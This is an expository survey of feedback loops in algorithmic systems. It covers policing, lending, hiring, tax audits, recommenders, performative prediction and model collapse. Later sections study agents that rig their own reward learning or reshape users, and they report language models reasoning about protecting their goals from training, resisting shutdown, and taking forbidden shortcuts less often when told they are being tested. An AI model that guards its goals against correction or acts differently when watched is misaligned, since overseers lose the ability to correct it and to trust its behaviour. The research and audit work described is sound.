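Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, report a randomized experiment in Los Angeles. On 510 test days across three police divisions, officers were randomly assigned a map drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The shares of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the marked areas were about twice as high with the algorithm's maps, but so was recorded crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

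The trial is good evidence about the immediate effect of changing maps, but it provides little evidence about a slow feedback loop, because both kinds of map drew on records from the same divisions and any gradual drift would have affected both. The algorithm also used data on burglaries and vehicle crimes, which are mostly reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion over.

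The alternative to a prediction program may also have a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with two versions of hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes cluster. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in 87.5% of scenarios and divided patrols most equally between Black and white neighbourhoods in 62.5%. But its patrols grew more unequal across individual neighbourhoods in every scenario. The same happened in 75% of scenarios with one version of hot-spot policing and 37.5% with the other.

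The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol was trained on. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it was trained on all crimes. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from Oakland applies to another city.

### Loans that nobody made

A lender's data have a gap where the refused applicants should be.

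In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) ask when a lender can recover from a bad first rule. Suppose a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is at least 70%, and every applicant with a credit score above 620 meets that threshold. The lender starts cautiously and approves only applicants with scores above 700. Every group it approves is profitable, so it finds no reason in its data to lower the cut-off.

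Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank in this position never reaches the best rule if its rules are deterministic and each update approves only people whom the previous rule would also have approved. Some common learning methods behave this way when they make no errors on their training data. Repayment is usually too unpredictable for a model to fit the data that well, and a model may also extrapolate to lower scores and approve some applicants who have them. The theorem can therefore apply to lenders that use a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't apply to all of them.

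Lenders can't depend on extrapolating from the applicants they accept to those they reject. A simulation based on real credit-score distributions drew 10,000 scores, fitted a model to the repayments of applicants above an initial cut-off, and used the model to set a new lending rule. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules, however much data the lender collected. Lower initial cut-offs led to rules that came close to the best achievable profit.

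A lender can escape the trap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. It can then weight each observed outcome by the inverse of that applicant's chance of approval to estimate how any other approval rule would perform. For example, it can approve everyone who looks creditworthy and a small random share of the rest. As that share shrinks, profit approaches the best possible. Approving every n-th applicant it would otherwise refuse would also work, as long as applicants' positions in the count are unrelated to their characteristics.

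A bank can test its cut-off at little cost by approving a small random sample of the applicants just below it. If a repaid loan gains the bank 0.3 units and a default loses 0.7, the bank breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. A bank that believes 60% of the 1,000 applicants just below its cut-off would repay expects to lose 5 units by approving 50 of them at random. If the true rate is 75%, the sample's repayment rate will probably be about two standard errors above the bank's estimate, and approving 1,000 similar applicants next year would gain 50 units.

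### Hiring and tax audits

Employers have the same gap in their data, because they never learn how the applicants they didn't interview would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm to compare the firm's recruiters with two programs that choose whom to interview. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired and retrains on the results, so it is a passive learner. The other adds a UCB bonus for applicants whose predicted chance is less certain.

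| Who chooses | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Passive program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs also chose more women than the recruiters did. The exploring program had no diversity target, but it favoured groups that were rare in the firm's records because its predictions about them were less certain.

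These estimates come from past records, not a live trial. The hiring rates were calculated with propensity weighting, which gives wrong estimates if recruiters noticed something about applicants that the records leave out. Li and colleagues checked for this by using the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners. Applicants picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests the screeners had no useful private information. "Hired" means the applicant received and accepted an offer, which doesn't measure how well they did the job, though performance data for a small group pointed the same way.

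Random audits give tax offices data that lenders and employers usually lack. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, as well as returns it considers suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different selection rules. Each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, received the real audit results a year later, and also had to estimate average underpayment across all taxpayers.

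| Rule | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The adaptive method groups tax returns by predicted underpayment. It picks a group at random, favoring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group. Each return's probability of being audited is therefore known.

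The first three rules found similar amounts of money, and the differences could be due to chance. Greedy selection didn't get stuck, probably because taxpayers vary so much and the pool changed every year. The pool was also a random sample, which may have helped. But a tax office that relied on greedy selection would have badly misjudged how much tax people owe, because it would have had a false picture of the taxpayers it didn't select.

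Henderson and colleagues prefer the adaptive method because policy requires unbiased estimates, but the method's large spread is a serious drawback for a single estimate. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for the adaptive method, 19% for greedy and 10% for epsilon-greedy. The adaptive method makes more sense if the office can average over many years or accept less revenue in exchange for a narrower spread.

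### Recommendations

A recommender system learns from clicks, and people can click only on what they see. Chaney and colleagues simulated several such systems in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). When the systems trained on clicks that earlier recommendations had influenced, users' behaviour became more alike without making them correspondingly better off. Some convergence is harmless, since good recommendations may lead many people to the same good film, so the study compared these systems with a simulated ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. Users' behaviour became more alike than it did under the ideal system.

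Those users were simulated, and real ones also find things through friends, searches and advertising. Live experiments on exploration are harder to run than they look. If a video service explores for half its users, what it learns about new videos also improves recommendations for the other half, so an ordinary comparison of the two halves misses much of the benefit. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a team at Google divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group's exploration could help only that group. In experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users, exploration increased the number of videos that found an audience, and the team linked a larger stock of such videos to higher user satisfaction over time.

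The simulations show how a feedback loop can narrow what people choose, and the live experiments show that a large platform gained from exploring. Neither measures how much choices have narrowed on real platforms.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

In the cases so far, decisions mostly affect which outcomes people see, but a prediction can also change the outcomes themselves. A lender that charges more interest to applicants it predicts are risky makes it harder for them to repay. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction.

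Suppose an agency publishes the probability θ that a bank will fail this year. Gloomy forecasts frighten depositors, so the true probability of failure is p = 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the agency starts with a forecast of 0.3, 45% of such banks will fail. If it then raises its forecast to 0.45, 52.5% will fail. Each update halves the remaining distance to 0.6, a stable point where the forecast matches the failure rate, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

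An optimal point is a forecast with the lowest error once its own effect is included. The expected squared error is

(θ − p)² + p(1 − p) = 0.30 − 0.1θ,

which is 0.24 at the stable point and falls to 0.20 at θ = 1. A forecast of certain failure is wrong for one bank in five, but it scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable. So "optimal" here means optimal for the forecaster's score. For depositors, the best forecast is 0, which leads to a failure rate of 30%. A system rewarded for accuracy could therefore gain by changing the people it makes predictions about.

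A routine accuracy check won't reveal this, because at the stable point the results match the forecasts, as they did for the stuck seller. Yet half of the failures would not have happened if the forecast had been 0. To find the effect, somebody has to vary the forecast, or at least who sees it.

Retraining may not converge either. If p changes by b for each unit change in θ, every update multiplies the distance from the stable point by b, so the forecasts converge when b is between −1 and 1. A traffic app whose warnings send too many drivers onto the other road may have a b below −1, in which case its forecasts will swing back and forth instead of converging.

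### Models trained on the output of models

Language models learn from web text, and some of that text now comes from earlier language models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first and quality then deteriorates. They called this "model collapse".

Rare content is vulnerable because its loss is permanent. If one sentence in a thousand contains some unusual fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only reproduces its sample will then never output the fact, and neither will any model trained solely on its output.

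Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the result depends on throwing the original data away. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, from n observations with variance σ². The first model's estimate has variance σ²/n. If every later model sees only n new observations generated by its predecessor, each generation adds another σ²/n, so after 100 generations the variance is 100σ²/n. If the developers instead keep all the old data and add to it, generation k moves the estimate by only 1/k of its new sampling error. The total variance is then

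(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.64σ²/n. Keeping the real data prevents the runaway error, but the 99 synthetic batches are still worse than useless here, since the first model's variance was σ²/n without them. A hundred batches of real data would have cut it to σ²/(100n).

*Strong Model Collapse*, published in 2025 by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop larger datasets from improving a model. In the averaging example, if 1% of the observations are too high by 10, the estimate ends up too high by 0.1 no matter how many observations there are. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued in 2025 that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things, and that the most alarming versions depend on conditions unlike those in which developers train models.

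Selection also matters. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier, language models improved when trained on their own responses because a checker or rater judged the responses, which added outside information. People who publish a model's text often choose or correct it first, which may have a similar but weaker effect. The risk is greatest for facts and styles that are rare in the real data and that nobody checks for.

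### How to audit a system for loops

1. Draw the loop. List every field in the training data and write down whose action created it. Crimes found by patrols and crimes reported by victims need separate labels, because Ensign and colleagues' correction applies only to the former. Include effects on people's behaviour, such as residents who stop calling the police.

2. Find the missing outcomes. For each range of the system's scores, count how many cases have a known result. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes US Border Patrol software that scans licence-plate data and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. Even complete records of those stops could not show how often officers would find an offence in cars that the software ignored. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the flags are better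 than chance.

3. Compare accuracy on randomly chosen cases with accuracy on cases that the system chose. The second figure alone can look excellent while the system misjudges everyone else, as greedy selection did with taxpayers. The random sample needn't be huge. With 400 cases, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

4. Replay the system on simulated data with a known truth. Give two districts equal crime, or two groups of applicants equal repayment rates, and see whether the system's treatment of them drifts apart over many runs. Then repeat the runs without retraining. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for recommender systems, makes this comparison between single and repeated training, which separates the loop from faults in the original data. *FairSense* (2025) includes a policing case in which a program sends extra officers to the 50 squares with the highest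 predicted crime. Vary the doubtful assumptions too, such as how much more crime extra officers find, since the size of the loop depends on them.

5. Keep a random share of decisions, and log their propensities. *Beyond Ads* argues that this can also settle part of a dispute over whether to assess public algorithms before or after their release. Before release nobody knows the effects, and afterwards the harm may be done, but a system with some random decisions lets an agency measure effects early and adjust or stop.

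### When randomising is unfair or unlawful

Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants on a coin flip, and few people would defend it. The case against random tax audits is less clear. They take up honest taxpayers' time and worry them, and in the IRS replay 53% of random audits found almost nothing, compared with 37% of greedy ones. But US budget guidelines issued in 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, which are hard to produce without some random selection.

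Randomly approving a few applicants whom the model would refuse is generally easier to justify than randomly refusing a few whom it would approve, because the first gives people a benefit and the second imposes a burden. Even approval can do harm, since a borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who never got the loan. Randomising close to the cut-off is also easier to defend, because there is little reason to prefer one person to another there. But it gives no information about people far from the cut-off, for whom the system's predictions may be least accurate.

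The law may rule out the most informative experiment. American police generally need reasonable suspicion to stop a particular driver, so officers can't pull over random cars to test the Border Patrol's software. Li and colleagues note that employers who reserve interviews by race face legal challenges. The exploring program in their study uses no explicit quotas, and a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

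An auditor can often randomise something other than the decision itself. The Los Angeles trial randomised the maps but not officers' decisions about whom to arrest. Where even that is impossible, an outside survey can supply some of the missing outcomes, as the health survey did for drug use in Oakland. Many organisations also assign cases at random to staff who differ in strictness. A lender that does so can learn how people near the margin of approval repay by looking at the applicants whom only its lenient officers approve, without randomising any individual loan decision.

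## Removing the incentive to steer what is learned

A forecaster that can raise its score by influencing the outcome it predicts has an incentive to do so. The problem gets worse when an agent has to learn its goal as well as pursue it, because its actions may then affect which goal it learns.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which task people want done and can ask one of two supervisors. It knows in advance that supervisor 1 will name a task with a maximum reward of 1, and supervisor 2 will name one with a maximum reward of 3. Its designer has told it to adopt whichever task it hears and earn as much reward as possible from it. The agent therefore asks supervisor 2. It would do so even if everybody wanted the task that supervisor 1 would name, because it compares only the maximum rewards.

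The agent learns nothing from either supervisor's answer, because it can already predict both. But the choice of supervisor changes its reward by 2, so it would give up almost 2 units of reward for access to supervisor 2. It would do this to get the answer that leads to more reward, whereas an agent that seeks information gives up reward to find out which facts are true, without knowing beforehand what it will hear.

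### Two conditions on learning a goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that a well-behaved learning process should meet. The paper's agent learns its reward function from the history of its own actions and observations. After a complete history h, the learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function. The expected reward function, e(h), is the average of these functions weighted by their probabilities.

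A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π that the agent might follow. The agent can still learn about its goal, but it can't push the goal in a chosen direction on average. The seller's belief in the pricing example had the same martingale property. In the supervisor example, asking supervisor 1 leads to one reward function with certainty and asking supervisor 2 leads to another, so the process is riggable.

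A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the environment, which actions can reveal but not change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives each reward function R a probability in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The history then affects the goal only through what it reveals about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, so the supervisor example, which is riggable, breaks both conditions. It would meet both if the supervisors always agreed and the agent didn't know what they would say, because asking either one would then reveal the same fact.

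An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

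Armstrong and colleagues prove that, over a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. The chess player's counterpart could be an agent that believes its goal was fixed from the start and that the swap changes how the coin lands. This agent would also play to lose, so the equivalence does not show that an agent has learned the goal its designer intended.

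### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, where an agent asks its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, and collecting a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if the goal is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent gives each goal a weight of one half until it visits a parent, and the first parent it visits determines its goal.

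The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
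| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing; the answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but not on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a detour to hear something it already knows, because only the visit makes banking its official goal, even though going straight to the money would have been better for both goals. In the second case, it avoids asking a question because the answer would give it a goal that yields less reward. In the third case, the process is unriggable, but the agent still goes to the wrong parent to save two moves.

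The detour is an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following a policy that is worse than another for every goal the agent might learn. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the optimal agent do it.

An ordinary decision-maker with a fixed goal never needs to avoid free information, because it can ignore what it hears. A designer should therefore be suspicious of an agent that gives up reward to avoid an answer or to hear one it can predict. But this behavior doesn't prove that the learning process is faulty. If asking a question involved visiting its mother, an agent with a fixed reward for those visits would go out of its way to ask her even when it could predict her answer. The designer therefore also has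 to examine how the agent learns its goal.

### Systems that make their own task easier

An agent with a fixed goal can also gain by changing the people or data it deals with. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. Changing one's own inputs isn't always bad. A collision warning, for example, is designed to prevent the collision it predicts.

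Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two small tests to find out which training methods make a learner act on such incentives.

In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers with an average of zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the current error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. A learner that adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error won't discover this, because the benefit comes a step later.

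The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so always defecting earns an average of −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. The designers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should consider only the current reward and defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward to improve its later situation.

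Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Their objective had not changed, but a learner whose earlier choices had made its present task easier scored well and got copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

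Cooperation can also arise without population-based training. In three of five runs, a simple Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero and ε = 0.1 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happened because the agent's data depended on its own actions. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its records of defecting followed another defection and had a reward of −0.5, while most of its records of cooperating followed cooperation and had a reward of 0. Defecting therefore looked no better than cooperating, though at each step it gave a higher immediate reward.

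Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

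Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news site. There, showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story used the site less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

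Recommenders with less than 60% accuracy changed their readers less under population-based training than under ordinary training. Only more accurate recommenders changed readers more under population-based training, so a test on a weak early version could miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues built the effects on readers into the simulation, so the result is evidence about what a training method can do when users are changeable, but it doesn't show how changeable real readers are.

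### Penalising changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes measuring a recommender's effect on its users before release. It uses a model of preference change, learned from data, to predict the changes that a new policy would cause. It then compares those changes with "safe shifts" to decide which are acceptable. The benchmarks for this comparison include users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

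In simulation, recommenders trained with a penalty for unwanted changes stayed significantly closer to these benchmarks. The estimated scores also ranked the trained systems in the same order as scores calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

This check isn't possible with real people, because nobody can observe their preferences directly. The method needs a model of how people choose, and accurately predicting their clicks only partly confirms that model. A policy trained against the penalty may also drift towards causing changes that the model fails to detect, as policies trained inside a world model drift towards actions whose outcomes it predicts wrongly.

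The choice of benchmark also matters. Krueger and colleagues point out that people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender designed to keep everyone's preferences unchanged would have an incentive to hide such arguments.

### What the other remedies cost

A penalty lowers the net reward for steering what is learned but leaves the incentive in place. Other remedies are meant to remove the incentive, but each also discards information.

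Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual agent removes the causal path from the agent's actions to its goal. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the reward was written an hour ago, the agent can't affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The counterfactual agent's goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, so writing a note doesn't change it.

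The same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever the original process would have learned under that policy. In the grid example, the default policy was to walk to the mother. The agent may still go and ask her if it doesn't know what she would say, so it can keep learning.

This approach gives up correction while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable. If the agent does something harmful that nobody foresaw, a supervisor's objection counts only as evidence of what the default policy would have revealed. The designer therefore has to settle many details beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and "a parent".

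A simpler way to remove a forecaster's incentive to steer outcomes is to score only the forecasts that nobody acted on. Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle" of this kind in 2017. In the earlier bank example, 30% of banks would fail even if no forecast frightened their depositors. If the agency withholds a random 5% of its forecasts and trains the system only on those cases, the system learns to forecast a 30% chance of failure and gains nothing by causing panic.

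Training on only the 500 withheld forecasts out of 10,000 raises the standard error of the estimated failure rate from about 0.005 to 0.020, and nobody benefits from those 500 forecasts. The system also learns to predict the failure rate when its forecast is withheld. The rate would be higher if the forecast were published, because publishing a forecast of 0.3 would make more banks fail. Analysts can compare withheld and published cases to measure the effect of publishing, but using that comparison to score the system would restore its incentive to steer what is learned.

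This remedy suits systems that give advice but not robots, because an action that nobody carries out has no result to score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a safety argument for a "Scientist AI", a predictor with no stake in the consequences of its answers, and discusses performative prediction as one objection to that argument.

Designers can also decide in advance how they collect feedback. In the supervisor example, they could toss a coin to decide whom the agent asks. The expected reward function is then an even mixture of the two supervisors' reward functions, whatever the agent does, as long as it can't influence what the supervisors say. However, the coin toss doesn't show which supervisor is right, and the agent can no longer go to the one who knows more.

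For language models, a fixed schedule of questions would lose the benefit of choosing informative comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' rule suggests a compromise. It selects comparisons based only on how uncertain the reward model is about them, and ignores which answer would give the language model a higher reward.

Developers can go further and freeze the reward model before training starts. The language model then can't increase its reward by influencing future ratings, but it can still exploit the reward model's existing errors, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. New ratings would correct such errors, but they would also let the language model's outputs influence the reward model again.

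Isolating a model during training doesn't solve this problem, because the incentive to steer comes from the feedback that the model receives inside.

### Language models that reason about their own training

Training changes a model based on how the model acts, so the model's choices during training can limit how it changes. Some recent language models have written about this possibility in their reasoning.

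Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, and found this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard tests. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

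The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes a passage in which the model described resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same kind of reasoning to keep them. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

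Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a related episode during training. The model believed that the published answer to a question was wrong but expected the grader to reward it. It considered how its choice might affect its honesty after training, appeared to dismiss the thought, and gave the published answer. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training.

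These observations show that current models can produce such reasoning without anyone asking for it. They don't establish how often this happens, because neither the word "occasionally" nor a single episode gives a rate. The transcripts also don't show that the reasoning caused the action. In the Mythos episode, the model might have given the expected answer simply because it expected a reward. Determining whether any of these choices changed the result of training would require comparing training runs.

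The written reasoning may also be mistaken. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognised an alignment test but drew the wrong conclusion about which behaviour it rewarded. By the end of some training runs, the reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model that misjudges what training rewards could change itself in a way it didn't intend. The absence of such reasoning from the transcripts doesn't rule out steering, because the learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests steered without reasoning about anything.

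Testing whether a belief affects a model's behaviour requires changing what the model is told and measuring what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test of this kind in one environment, using an added line that said the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% without it and 53% with it. This result concerns beliefs about being tested, but a similar experiment could vary what a model believes about training.

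Without such a comparison, even a precise count can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts had a high score for awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Tests on a finished model also can't show how a habit of reasoning about training developed. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, and urge developers to disclose it if they find it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This method could help show whether reward favours reasoning about training or whether the habit spreads for some other reason.
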